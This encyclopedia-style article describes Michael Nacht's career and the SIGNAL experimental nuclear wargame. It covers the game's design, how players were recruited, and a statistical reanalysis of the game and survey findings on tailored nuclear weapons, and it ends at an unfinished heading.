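# Michael Nacht and the SIGNAL experimental wargame

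## Michael Nacht and the case for wargames as experiments

Michael Nacht (born 1942) is an American scholar of nuclear strategy at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former Assistant Secretary of Defense. From 2017 he led the Project on Nuclear Gaming, a consortium of Berkeley and two US national laboratories that tried to turn the wargame into a controlled experiment. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which human players make decisions that affect one another or the outcome. In the project's game, SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands), three invented countries compete, two of them with nuclear weapons. The researchers could run it hundreds of times, alter the arsenals in some of the games, and count how often a player used a nuclear weapon.

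Nacht came to nuclear strategy through engineering and mathematics. He earned a bachelor's degree in aeronautics and astronautics, followed by master's degrees in statistics, operations research (the mathematical study of planning and allocation) and political science. He completed a doctorate in political science at Columbia in 1973. He began his career working on missile aerodynamics at NASA, according to the White House biography that Inside Defense published when President Obama nominated him to a Pentagon post. He then taught at Harvard, where he was a founding co-editor of the journal *International Security*, and later ran the public policy schools at the University of Maryland (1986–1994) and Berkeley (1998–2008).

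Between the two deanships, Nacht spent three years at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he led its work on nuclear reductions with Russia and opened arms control talks with China. He served as Assistant Secretary of Defense for Global Strategic Affairs in 2009–2010. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) credits him with a key role in that period's Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out the purpose of an administration's nuclear weapons. His statistics degree is the most relevant part of his background here, because the project's criticism of nuclear strategy was statistical.

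### A subject with hardly any data

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from some act by threatening consequences that outweigh the gain. When it fails, the danger is escalation, in which a conflict becomes more destructive. According to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn treated escalation as a competition in risk-taking and resolve, restrained by each side's fear that the other would overreact. Kahn also drew up a ladder of increasingly violent steps. It includes the nuclear threshold, the point at which a conflict passes from non-nuclear to nuclear weapons.

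Nacht's project examined whether the kind of weapon in the arsenal moves that threshold. A tailored nuclear weapon is designed for a limited or special effect, such as a precise low-yield bomb or a device that damages equipment with an electromagnetic pulse. In the slides *Gaming Methods for Studying Deterrence in Hypothetical Escalation Scenarios*, Reinhardt (2019), one of the project's Sandia researchers, collects the arguments about such weapons. Critics argue that they blur the line between conventional and nuclear war and lower the threshold for using them. Critics also warn that an adversary may be unable to tell a low-yield attack from a high-yield one, and may respond as if it were the larger. Defenders argue that a weapon likely to kill fewer civilians makes a more credible threat in a regional conflict, and that a credible threat may never have to be carried out.

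Both arguments can start from the premise that a small weapon is easier to use, but they lead to opposite conclusions about how often anyone would use it. Reasoning alone cannot show which effect is larger.

Experience doesn't help either, because there has never been a nuclear exchange between two nuclear-armed states. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when no other country had any, and no state has used one in war since. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, the paper that eventually reported SIGNAL's results, Reddie and Goldblum describe the debate over tailored weapons as entirely theoretical because there is no data.

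### What the older methods can show

Historical cases are the only source of evidence in which leaders faced real consequences. Datasets such as Militarized Interstate Disputes also let scholars look for patterns across many conflicts. But nuclear crises are rare, and Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* that so many factors can influence a crisis that it is hard to generalize from a few. Scholars also cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis with a different arsenal to see whether the weapons affected the outcome.

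Goldblum, Reddie and Reinhardt (2019) go further in *Wargames as experiments*, arguing that the Peloponnesian War can teach "probably not much" about cyber and nuclear conflict, and the First World War no more about hypersonic weapons. This seems to dismiss history a little too quickly, since it at least shows how leaders have read each other's threats. Small nuclear weapons are not new either, as the United States tested a one-kiloton device in 1951. But the historical record still does not include the event that the theories are about.

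Formal models use deduction in place of the missing data. A game theorist assigns each side its knowledge and preferences, then works out what rational players would do. The result is exact, and it shows which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Lakkaraju and colleagues complain that much of the work on nuclear deterrence is limited to two players and a single round, often without uncertainty. Adding a third player changes the nature of the problem. In some versions of the "truel", a duel among three shooters, the worst shot does best by firing into the air and leaving the other two to shoot at each other.

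The computation is also difficult. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, is hard in general even with two players, and other standard solutions become hard with a third player or hidden information. The more serious problem, which a faster computer would not solve, is that the modeler has to supply the players' preferences, and a leader's willingness to use a small nuclear weapon is itself in dispute.

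A survey experiment gives respondents randomly chosen versions of a scenario and compares their answers. It is cheap and can reach thousands of people. Random assignment, which history cannot offer, makes a difference in the answers evidence of cause. Andrew Reddie, then a doctoral student on the project, objected in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019) that respondents have "no skin in the game", since they win or lose nothing by their answers.

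The objection also applies to games to some extent, since a player who starts a nuclear war loses only points. A better reason to prefer games is that players respond to each other and have to deal with the situation they create over several rounds. A survey respondent makes one decision about a situation the researcher wrote.

### The seminar wargame and its umpires

Governments already used seminar wargames, which involve human opponents and are usually run only once each. Officials or experts form teams that represent countries, often "Blue" for their own side and "Red" for the adversary. The organizers present a scenario, and each team discusses it and describes in its own words what it would do. A group of umpires, called the "white cell", then decides the consequences of those moves, a process known as adjudication. The umpires also add events of their own where the game's purpose calls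 for them, then present the new situation for the next round.

The format's strengths are that its players may be the people who would advise a president, and that they can propose moves no designer thought of. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, accept it for teaching and for exploring a problem, but not for analysis, where somebody concludes from the game that a weapon or a policy causes a certain outcome. A single game has no comparison case, so if Blue uses a nuclear weapon, nobody can tell from the game whether the cause was the weapon under study, the scenario, or one forceful general at the table.

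Running more seminar games does not automatically help, because their scenarios differ. Reddie told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that researchers cannot pool data from a game about Vietnam with data from one about Korea. Even within a series on one subject, organizers often change the design between games.

The white cell is a further difficulty. Its members stand outside the conflict but make the rulings that drive it, so the outcome reflects their beliefs about war as well as the players' choices. Goldblum and Reddie warn that, in the worst case, the umpires could steer the game toward a result that justifies a program the game's sponsor already wants. Lakkaraju and colleagues also note that senior players are expensive to assemble, and that researchers have to convert hours of talk into data by hand, which can introduce bias at each step.

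Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a "complexity-scarcity gap," in which the situations that matter are too complex to model from first principles and the historical data are too sparse to fill in what the models leave out.

### From cheap games to statistical inference

In *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science* in 2018 with Nacht as the fifth of six authors, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed using wargames as experiments. They noted that militaries and policymakers had relied on wargames to think through nuclear strategy since the start of the Cold War. By 2018, wargames had become cheaper to make and run, because drag-and-drop development software let a small team build a digital game and cloud computing let very large numbers of people play it.

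Many players can produce many games, and if researchers borrow experimental methods from the social sciences, those games can yield "human-derived, large-n datasets" (n is the number of observations) that support replicable, quantitative analysis. Vu (2019) reports in *Bringing out the science of wargames* that Berkeley students had a prototype of SIGNAL in four months, which supports the claim about cost.

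Scholars had looked for data in games before. *Next-generation wargames* cites studies of the commercial virtual worlds *Second Life* and *World of Warcraft*, and work on what researchers might learn about real epidemics from virtual worlds. Those researchers mostly had to use worlds that others had already built, while the 2018 proposal was to build the game around the research question.

The weight that the argument puts on the number of plays comes from elementary statistics. Treat each game as a toss of a biased coin that comes up "nuclear" with probability p₁ when players have tailored weapons and p₀ when they do not. The quantity of interest is the difference, p₁ − p₀. If a team plays n games of each kind, the standard error of its estimate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

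√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n ).

Suppose both probabilities are near one half. With 20 games of each kind the standard error is about 16 percentage points, which makes the usual 95 percent margin about 31 points either way, and only a huge effect would stand out. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to 5 points and the margin to about 10. One game of each kind shows only that the two outcomes are possible. (The formula assumes that the games are independent of one another, which becomes doubtful if the same people keep coming back to play.)

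Researchers need control over the conditions as well as numbers. Goldblum and Reddie explain the design with the example of hypersonic missiles. The researchers run one set of games in which players have the missiles (the treatment) and another in which they do not (the control), keeping the rest of the rules and the scenario the same. They assign players to the two sets at random so that cautious or reckless people are not concentrated in one of them. Fixed rules can replace the umpires, known as the white cell, so that their judgment does not affect the result. An experimental wargame is one that meets these requirements and that others can repeat.

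One limitation of the method is that fixed rules prevent players from inventing moves. Another is that an online game open to anyone will mostly attract people who have never advised a government. Lakkaraju and colleagues respond that the aim is to detect a change in behavior between two conditions, and that players need not act as they would in the real world for this purpose. They are right about comparisons within the game. But the policy question is about real arsenals, and applying the game's results to them requires a further argument about external validity, which no number of plays can provide.

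People also disagree about what wargames are good for. PolicyEd, a teaching site of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, agrees that wargames need enough players and repetitions, but sees their main value as understanding why players choose as they do, rather than producing better data about outcomes. In *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, project researchers Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023) present traditional and experimental games as complements, with the former generating ideas and the latter testing them.

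### The project and Nacht's part in it

Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the project. Its September 2017 announcement, *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*, listed $500,000 for Berkeley, in partnership with Sandia and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories. This was the largest of the eight awards, which were chosen from 50 proposals. The grant was for studying what tailored and low-yield weapons imply for strategic stability, through "serious games" that would confront national experts and university students with escalation dilemmas.

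*Experimental Gaming* (Reddie, 2019) describes what each institution contributed. Berkeley provided its public policy school and a government-sponsored consortium that trains nuclear specialists. Sandia brought systems analysis and experience with serious games, while Livermore brought knowledge of weapons effects and international security and hosted workshops. Both laboratories work on the US nuclear arsenal, which makes the worry about sponsors and umpires somewhat more relevant. The project ran from October 2017 to March 2020.

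Nacht was its principal investigator, the researcher responsible for a funded project. Vu names Sheryl Hingorani of Sandia and Wes Spain of Livermore as co-principal investigators, while Reddie's slides list all three as "PI", one for each institution. According to Vu, Nacht, who had consulted for both laboratories, facilitated the collaboration with them and drew on his decades in nuclear policy to help structure the game and analyze the data. Berkeley students programmed the game under the guidance of Jonathan Whetzel of Sandia.

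When the online version came out in May 2019, Nacht said that wargaming had had "a great deal of theory and very little data", and that there would now be data to go with the theory. He was predicting this, because the public had not yet played the online game.

Nacht is an author on three of the project's papers. The first is the 2018 article. The second is a reply to criticism from researchers at the RAND Corporation, which *Science* printed together with their letter, *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019). The third, *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022), describes the game's design. Nacht is one of its 21 authors and appears in the alphabetical part of the list.

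Nacht did not co-write the 2019 article by Goldblum, Reddie and Reinhardt, the 2020 paper on the complexity-scarcity gap, or the 2023 paper with the experimental results. Reddie and Goldblum wrote the 2023 paper on their own and thank him in it.

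## How SIGNAL turns a game into an experiment

Letchford and colleagues, in the 2022 design paper that Nacht co-wrote, list five requirements for an experimental wargame: randomization, replicability, controllability, instrumentation and neutrality.

SIGNAL's online software assigned waiting players to games at random, and at board-game events the staff drew both the opponents and the experimental condition by lot. Because the map and rules are fixed, researchers can replicate the game from the same starting position. They can also change the nuclear arsenals while keeping everything else the same.

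Instrumentation means recording what players do with as little human interpretation as possible, which the online version did automatically. Neutrality means that neither the rules nor the staff should push players toward a particular answer, and that players have real alternatives to a nuclear strike. Neutrality is the hardest requirement to meet because any rule makes some actions more attractive than others.

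### The map and the score

SIGNAL's three countries, Green, Purple and Orange, lie on a map of hexagonal cells, or "hexes". *SIGNAL Game Manual* (Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2020) gives Green 44 hexes, Purple 42 and Orange 37. Grey "minor states" of three hexes each are scattered among the countries, and no player controls them at the start. A player gains access to a minor state's resources by having more military bases there than either rival, or by invading the hex that holds the resource.

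Iron makes building cheaper, oil makes most conventional military actions cheaper, precious metal brings in money, and food supports population. Iron and oil don't run out with use, so a second source of either is worth little to its owner but a lot to a player who has none. The designers left each nuclear power short of either iron or oil and gave Orange a surplus, so that everyone had a reason to trade.

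The minor states were meant to give players something to fight over without threatening anyone's survival, and this seems to have worked. Letchford and colleagues found that players put 39 percent of their markers on minor states, which make up about 17 percent of the map.

Each player has the same three goals, and everyone knows them. The infrastructure goal rewards towns, cities and military bases. The resources goal rewards access to resources and leftover coins. The defense goal, called "survival" in the manual, rewards losing as few home hexes as possible. On each goal, the best player gets two points, the middle player one and the last none, and tied players share the points. Orange gets one extra point for having no nuclear weapons. The player with the highest total after five rounds wins, but a player who has lost over half their hexes or their whole population cannot win.

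In the manual's sample game, Orange wins with 5.5 points to Purple's 4 and Green's 0.5. A player who dominates one goal and neglects the others earns only two points, which is not enough to win.

Since only rank matters, players can gain by building more or by leaving a rival with less. But if Green bombs Purple, Orange may also move up the rankings without spending a coin. This gives the two nuclear powers some reason to hold back that they would not have in a two-player game.

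### One round

A round begins with the signaling phase, which lasts up to five minutes online. All three players act at once, and each can place up to twelve tokens on hexes where they may act later and stage up to eight action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is for infrastructure, conventional military action or nuclear weapons. Rivals can see that Green has prepared a nuclear card, but not which weapon it is. They also cannot tell where Green might use it, because cards are not yet assigned to tokens.

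Tokens are free, but staging a card costs one coin, which the player gets back if they withdraw the card before the phase ends. Reddie and Goldblum compare this charge to "costly signaling", the idea in deterrence theory that a threat is more believable if making it requires giving something up. The charge is small, though, since players start with 25 coins.

Players also bargain during this phase. They can trade coins and resources, send messages to everyone or to one rival, and promise whatever they like. The software carries out the trades but does not enforce promises of protection or peace. Reddie and Goldblum saw players ask for no-first-use agreements and "nuclear umbrellas" (promises to defend a country with one's own nuclear weapons), and make and break alliances.

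In the action phase, players take turns, with a new random order for each rotation. On a turn, a player has 45 seconds to pass or to play one staged card on a hex where they have a token, paying the cost printed on the card. The phase ends when all three players pass in the same rotation. Only one player acts at a time because the designers wanted to see which action came in response to which. A player under attack can respond only with cards they have already staged, on hexes they have already marked, so anyone who prepared nothing has to wait for the next round.

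In the upkeep phase, the software counts each player's income, which is two coins for each town, four for each city and three for each source of precious metal. Players with more population than their food can support must remove some infrastructure. The software also updates the scores, and every card returns to its owner's hand, including nuclear cards just used. Arsenals therefore never shrink, and no attack can destroy an opponent's weapons, so players have no reason to fear a disarming first strike, a major concern in real nuclear strategy.

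### A threat, a bluff and a strike

An invented example shows how these rules work together. Suppose Purple has a base in a minor state and therefore receives that state's precious metal. In the third round, Green puts one token on the metal hex and another on a Purple city. Green stages two cards, one with a conventional back and one with a nuclear back, and sends Purple a private message threatening the city unless Purple gives up the metal. Purple refuses, places a token on the metal hex and stages a nuclear card. Green interprets Purple's token as a sign that Purple intends to defend the hex.

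Green moves first in the action phase and invades the metal hex with infantry. The attack has a 92 percent chance of success, because the hex holds a resource and Purple has not defended it. The attack succeeds, and Purple then plays a low-yield nuclear weapon on the same hex, destroying Green's troops and eliminating the metal for the rest of the game. Green could now carry out the threat against the city, but passes. The nuclear card was a bluff that cost Green one coin.

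If neither country had tailored weapons, Purple would have faced a different choice. A conventional missile would have removed the troops but left the metal in place, so Green could have invaded for it again. A high-yield weapon would have also destroyed two neighboring hexes, quite possibly including Purple's own base. Purple might have used the high-yield weapon anyway, or might have stayed below the nuclear threshold. SIGNAL was meant to measure which happens more often.

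### The weapons under test

In the control games, Green and Purple have only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the treatment games, both also have the two tailored types, low-yield and electromagnetic-pulse (EMP) weapons. Orange never has nuclear weapons. The arsenals of Green and Purple always match, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one side has tailored weapons.

| Nuclear card | Effect on the map | Nearest conventional substitute |
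|---|---|---|
| High-yield | Destroys the target hex and two adjacent hexes for the rest of the game | No close match: an invasion can take a hex, and a missile can clear it |
| Low-yield | Destroys the target hex for the rest of the game | Missile strike, which destroys what is on the hex but leaves the land usable |
| EMP | Disables infrastructure and occupying forces on the target and all adjacent hexes for the rest of the round | Cyber attack, which does the same to one hex or to the whole group, and sometimes fails |

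The high-yield figure comes from Armenta and colleagues. Reddie and Goldblum give six hexes in a footnote to their results paper, but the manual is probably right, since it describes six possible blast patterns of three hexes each, which may be the source of the "six".

The designers included the conventional substitutes so that players would never feel they had to use a nuclear weapon to reach a goal. Only permanently destroying a hex requires one. Letchford and colleagues found that players made considerable use of both high-yield and conventional cards, which suggests that they had a real choice between them. Players apparently saw little value in temporary damage. They used EMP weapons and cyber attacks less than other cards, so in practice the treatment mostly tested the low-yield bomb.

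Some of the substitutes are less reliable, however. Nuclear weapons and missiles always work, but an infantry attack on a defended military base succeeds only 28 percent of the time. This matters mainly to players who want to take another player's territory.

The number of cards is a more serious complication. The manual's usual set has four high-yield cards, two low-yield cards and two EMP cards. If the experiment used that set, players in the treatment games had twice as many nuclear cards as players in the control games. A rise in nuclear use could then come from having more weapons, having smaller ones, or both. Replacing some of the high-yield cards with tailored ones would have separated the two explanations.

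### What the designers traded away

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a "wargamer's trilemma". A research game needs analytical utility (data that can answer the question), contextual realism and player engagement, but increasing one tends to reduce another. Realistic detail makes it harder to isolate a cause and can bore the players. Extra options may make a game more interesting, but researchers then need to run more games to detect an effect. A very simple game produces clean data only as long as players care enough not to choose at random.

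SIGNAL's invented countries are the clearest example of its designers trading realism for analytical usefulness. Testers of early versions let even a faint resemblance to a real state guide how they played. According to Reddie and colleagues, they played the large, unlabeled country at the top of the map as "Russia" and the unlabeled region to its west as "Europe". The designers redrew the map to look as little like the world as possible and avoided having a red country, which players might have taken for an enemy. This helps the comparison, because players respond to the weapons rather than to their opinion of Russia. The drawback is that real leaders act on their opinions of each other, which SIGNAL deliberately leaves out.

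The designers wanted three players mainly to make cooperation possible. The final score is zero-sum, but two players can still work together to take points from the third. They can also gang up on a country that starts with an advantage, so the designers did not have to balance the starting positions perfectly. However, having three players makes the experiment's results noisier, because Green's decision to use a nuclear weapon may depend on what Orange has just promised Purple.

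Because SIGNAL has fixed rules instead of umpires, hundreds of games could run without staff. To make the rules short enough to learn, the designers left out anything irrelevant to the research question, including bombers, submarines and the passage of time. In the game, building a town takes as long as launching a missile. Letchford and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but argue that stated timescales would have favored weapons that players could use quickly.

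The designers also told players in advance that the game would end after five rounds. A country that strikes at the end need not fear retaliation, so the last round may be weak evidence about deterrence. The designers could have ended the game at a random point, but board-game events had to finish on time. To address this, Reddie and Goldblum analyzed the games both with and without the final round.

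The most debatable choice was not to penalize the use of nuclear weapons. They cost about as much as other military cards, and no neutral country protests or imposes sanctions. Letchford and colleagues reasoned that a built-in penalty would have discouraged the behavior they wanted to study. Players who wanted a rule against nuclear use had to create it themselves through threats, alliances and retaliation.

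Real leaders inherit a strong norm against nuclear use. Leaving it out of SIGNAL is a sensible way to avoid writing the answer into the rules, but it is harder to call neutral, because it is also a decision about how heavily to penalize nuclear use. A city in SIGNAL counts as two units of population, and the rules give no death toll for destroying one. The omission applies equally to treatment and control games, so it cannot by itself create a difference between them, but it could hide one. If players readily use nuclear weapons in both kinds of game, tailored weapons have little room to increase that use further.

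### The board and the browser

The project built SIGNAL as a board game and as an online game with nearly the same rules. A board session took about four hours, including instruction, and an online game took about one. Board players talked across the table and had no time limit for each phase. The online players were strangers who communicated through a chat window, and the software advanced them to the next phase when time ran out.

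*Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis* (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2019) describes how a board-game event worked. Players first learned the rules and played a practice round. Staff then randomly assigned them to opponents and to a condition for the real game. Players wrote down their own moves while trained helpers checked the sheets and answered questions. Four such events, held between December 2018 and May 2019 in California, in London and at a program for young nuclear specialists, produced 50 games.

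SIGNAL includes a practice round because players in early tests made poor choices in the first round and then had to live with them. Letchford and colleagues found it worth giving up some data to allow more practice.

The board sheets missed some of the most interesting behavior because they recorded tokens and cards only as they stood at the end of the signaling phase. In Sandia Lab News' *CALLING GAMERS*, Laura Epifanovskaya, a systems engineer on the project, described players who built up their weapons, asked each other whether they really wanted to do this, and then withdrew their signals and began to trade. Backing down in response to a threat is deterrence, but the sheets didn't capture it because the players had withdrawn their signals before the phase ended.

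The online version of SIGNAL logged each token and card as a player placed or withdrew it, along with trades, attacks and chat messages. In each game, one player's browser copied every event to a cloud database, labelled with the game, round, phase and turn (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021, *Experiences with SIGNAL*). Researchers could search the database for games that "went nuclear" and see how early this happened.

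People may play the board and online versions differently. Each country won about a third of the online games, but in the board games Orange won considerably more often than either nuclear power. Letchford and colleagues could not tell whether this was because people played differently face to face or because there were few board games.

### Finding the players

The board events drew on students, academics and national security professionals. For the online game, the team also recruited members of the public and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Others came through Berkeley's social science laboratory. Before playing, online players watched a short video, completed a tutorial and answered questions about their age, gender, politics and experience in national security.

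A game could not start until three people were online, and many visitors complained of waiting for several minutes. Whetzel and colleagues write that team members took turns on "play duty", joining when an automatic message alerted them that someone was waiting. The researchers later removed games with project members from the data. The team also organized events at fixed times, including an online festival on November 12, 2019, which *PoNG SIGNAL Playfest*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advertised to students, policy scholars and military experts. Whetzel (2020) reports in *Experimental Wargaming for Examining Strategic Impact of Emergent Capabilities* that more than 100 people played at once during the largest event that month. About a third of all players were unpaid, but paid players produced most of the games recorded for research.

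Whetzel (2020) reports in *SIGNAL Post-Mortem* that people played about 900 online games over six months, and roughly 430 were usable. For the design paper, the researchers dropped games that included project members or computer players and games that ended before three full rounds, leaving 447 online games and 32 played on the board. For the results paper, Reddie and Goldblum also required all three players to stay to the end and complete the questionnaire. They kept 425 games, 209 in the control condition and 216 in the treatment.

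Losing over half the games matters because players quit after the software had assigned them to a condition. If people left treatment games for different reasons than control games, comparing the remaining players would no longer be fair. The nearly equal totals are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show that the same kinds of people stayed in both conditions.

Some players stayed in the game without really competing. In Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, Goldblum acknowledged that SIGNAL is "hard to orient to", and confused players can make moves that have nothing to do with strategy. Letchford and colleagues also saw people provoke others for fun, use nuclear weapons at random, or try to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which is impossible because the three scores always add up to ten and players score only in whole and half points.

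Random assignment spreads these players across both conditions, but enough of them would still make it harder to detect any effect of tailored weapons on the other players. With the manual's usual cards, a nuclear-armed player who staged eight cards at random would have at least one nuclear card 93 percent of the time in a control game and 99 percent in a treatment game. If the player then used every staged card, nearly all of their games would go nuclear in either condition.

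## What the games and the survey found

Reddie and Goldblum trace the dispute over tailored weapons to the 1950s, when the United States relied on massive retaliation, the threat of an all-out nuclear response to even limited aggression. In 1955 the strategist Paul Nitze suggested that tailored weapons might make the country less vulnerable to Soviet nuclear blackmail. Ten years later Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, urged NATO to adopt "flexible response", in which nuclear weapons based in the region would give the alliance options short of an all-out attack. The dispute resumed in 2018, when the US Nuclear Posture Review announced a new low-yield warhead, the W76-2.

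Supporters of tailored nuclear weapons predict that they make a crisis more stable, because a threat to use a small weapon is easier to believe. Matthew Kroenig, for example, argues that the United States left Russia with a wide range of nuclear options by removing its tactical weapons from Europe. If the supporters are right, players should use nuclear weapons less often in games that include tailored weapons.

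Opponents predict the reverse. They argue that a weapon expected to kill fewer civilians weakens the moral norm against nuclear use. They also point to the "discrimination problem", the risk that an adversary will mistake a small attack for a large one, or a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Bernard Brodie warned in 1955 that once both sides used small weapons freely, the result would be much the same as in an all-out war.

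Tailored weapons may also make no difference, or these effects may cancel out. SIGNAL can measure the net effect, but it tests the discrimination problem only weakly, because the back of a staged card already shows whether a weapon is nuclear or conventional. All players also see which weapon was used before anyone can respond to a strike.

### Nuclear use in the games

Reddie and Goldblum counted a game as nuclear if anyone used a nuclear weapon of any type. They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of an event (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not):

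ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x

Here p is the probability that a game goes nuclear, and x is 0 for a control game and 1 for a treatment game. They estimated b₀ at 0.981 and b₁ at 0.021, with a standard error of 0.218 for b₁. These coefficients imply how many games went nuclear:

Control: p = 1 / (1 + e^−0.981) = 0.727, and 0.727 × 209 = 152 games

Treatment: p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.002) = 0.731, and 0.731 × 216 = 158 games

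Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of the games in each condition. The odds ratio, which is the odds of nuclear use in the treatment games divided by the odds in the control games, is e^0.021, or 1.02. A value of 1 would mean no difference. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio is e^(0.021 ± 1.96 × 0.218), or 0.67 to 1.57.

Popular Science reported this result as a 2 percent increase in the likelihood of nuclear conflict, and quoted Goldblum giving a margin of "plus or minus 20 percent". The 2 percent is a change in the odds, equivalent to a rise in probability of less than half a percentage point. Goldblum's margin seems to be about one standard error, half the usual 95 percent margin. The data are compatible with anything from an 8-percentage-point fall in probability to a 9-point rise.

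The standard error of the difference between the two proportions is about 4.3 percentage points. A true difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 12 points, to have an 80 percent chance of reaching statistical significance. SIGNAL could therefore easily have missed a rise from 73 to 80 percent. A 5-point rise in the chance that a real crisis goes nuclear would matter a great deal, but the team would have needed roughly 1,200 games of each kind to detect a rise of that size in the games with the same reliability.

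The result rules out a very large effect within the game, but not a smaller one. It does not support Reddie and Goldblum's summary that nuclear use "appears more likely" with tailored weapons, since a difference this small could easily have been in the opposite direction. Reinhardt and colleagues, presenting the same games, also mention a slight positive trend, but their main finding is that the difference was not statistically significant.

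Reinhardt and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that the nuclear powers were evenly matched, so neither gained an advantage from the new weapons. The other is that the presence and number of nuclear weapons may matter more than their type. But the claim about number is harder to support if the experiment used the card set in the manual, because players in treatment games then had twice as many nuclear cards without a detectable rise.

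A likelier reason is that nuclear use was already so common. The rules did not penalize it, so the game largely lacked the moral objection that a smaller weapon might overcome.

### Without the last round

Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without each game's final round, in which players could strike without fearing revenge. The coefficient rose to 0.214 (standard error 0.202), which implies nuclear use in 127 games in the control condition (61 percent) and 142 in the treatment condition (66 percent). The odds of nuclear use were 24 percent higher with tailored weapons, but the difference was still not statistically significant.

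Subtracting these counts from the full totals leaves 25 control games and 16 treatment games in which players used nuclear weapons only in the final round. Tailored weapons may therefore have led players to use nuclear weapons earlier without making nuclear use much more common by the end. Reinhardt and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a round-by-round analysis, where treatment games that included conflict generally escalated faster and control games stayed non-nuclear longer. They labeled those results preliminary and for illustration only. Both analyses use games from the same project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

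A good test would be to plan an analysis of the time to first nuclear use, then run it on new games. Speed matters in itself because a crisis that escalates later leaves more time to negotiate.

### The survey

Reddie and Goldblum had no real nuclear crises to check the game against, so they compared it with a survey experiment. Respondents advised the leader of a fictional country through three stages of a crisis. First an adversary planned a military base in a neighboring country, then an unknown source launched a cyber attack, and finally the respondents faced a nuclear threat.

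The researchers randomly assigned the respondent's country and the adversary each no nuclear weapons, high-yield weapons only, or both high-yield and tailored weapons, for nine possible combinations. The comparison with SIGNAL uses the 208 respondents in the two combinations where both sides had the same kinds of nuclear weapons.

In the survey, tailored weapons made a large difference. The coefficients imply that 34 of 104 respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only high-yield weapons, and 67 of 104 when they also had tailored ones. The probability nearly doubled, from 33 to 64 percent. The odds ratio is larger, at 3.7, because odds ratios exaggerate the relative change in probability when an event is this common.

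Reddie and Goldblum write that respondents were about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons. That figure seems to come from a misprint. Their text gives the coefficient as 1.136, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.1, but their table gives it as 1.316.

| Outcome | Without tailored weapons | With tailored weapons | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games: any nuclear use | 152 of 209 (73%) | 158 of 216 (73%) | 1.02 (0.67–1.57) |
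| Games: any nuclear use, last round removed | 127 of 209 (61%) | 142 of 216 (66%) | 1.24 (0.83–1.84) |
| Games: high-yield use | 149 of 209 (71%) | 149 of 216 (69%) | 0.90 (0.59–1.36) |
| Survey: any nuclear recommendation | 34 of 104 (33%) | 67 of 104 (64%) | 3.73 (2.10–6.62) |
| Survey: nuclear use in top five choices | 31 of 104 (30%) | 54 of 104 (52%) | 2.54 (1.44–4.50) |
| Survey: nuclear use in top three choices | 29 of 104 (28%) | 49 of 104 (47%) | 2.30 (1.30–4.10) |
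| Survey: nuclear use as top choice | 9 of 104 (9%) | 16 of 104 (15%) | 1.92 (0.81–4.56) |
| Survey: high-yield recommendation | 34 of 104 (33%) | 21 of 104 (20%) | 0.52 (0.28–0.98) |

Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, so those who chose a nuclear option did not necessarily prefer it. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents who ranked a nuclear option first, the numbers fell to 9 without tailored weapons and 16 with them, and the difference was no longer significant. They conclude that the effect weakens as respondents become more committed to nuclear use.

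The gap between the groups shrinks from 32 percentage points for the top five choices to 7 for the top choice, but the ratio between them stays at about 1.7 or 1.8. The difference loses statistical significance mostly because so few people put nuclear use first. Tailored weapons may have had much the same proportional effect on these respondents, but the survey was too small to show it.

### Did small weapons replace large ones?

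Supporters and opponents of tailored weapons both expect leaders to use them in place of some high-yield weapons. In the survey, 34 respondents without tailored weapons recommended high-yield use, compared with 21 respondents who had them. The difference is statistically significant, though the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio is very close to 1, which would mean no difference. Of the 67 respondents with tailored weapons who recommended nuclear use, 46 chose only tailored weapons.

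The games show little sign that players substituted tailored weapons for high-yield ones. At least one player used a high-yield weapon in 149 control games and 149 treatment games. Players used nuclear weapons in 158 treatment games, but they used only tailored weapons in just nine of those. Reddie and Goldblum say both methods support substitution, which overstates the evidence from the games.

The researchers' measure may partly explain this result. It records only whether anyone used a high-yield weapon, so a game with one high-yield strike counts the same as a game with six. Players could have replaced half of their high-yield strikes with smaller ones without changing the measure. The online software logged every card, so the researchers could count strikes instead.

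The two sets of control figures are also slightly inconsistent. High-yield weapons were the only nuclear weapons in the control games, so the number of games with any nuclear use should equal the number with high-yield use. The coefficients imply 152 games with any nuclear use and 149 with high-yield use. Three games are too few to affect the conclusions, but the difference suggests a small error in how the researchers coded or analyzed the data.

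### Women, experts and first use

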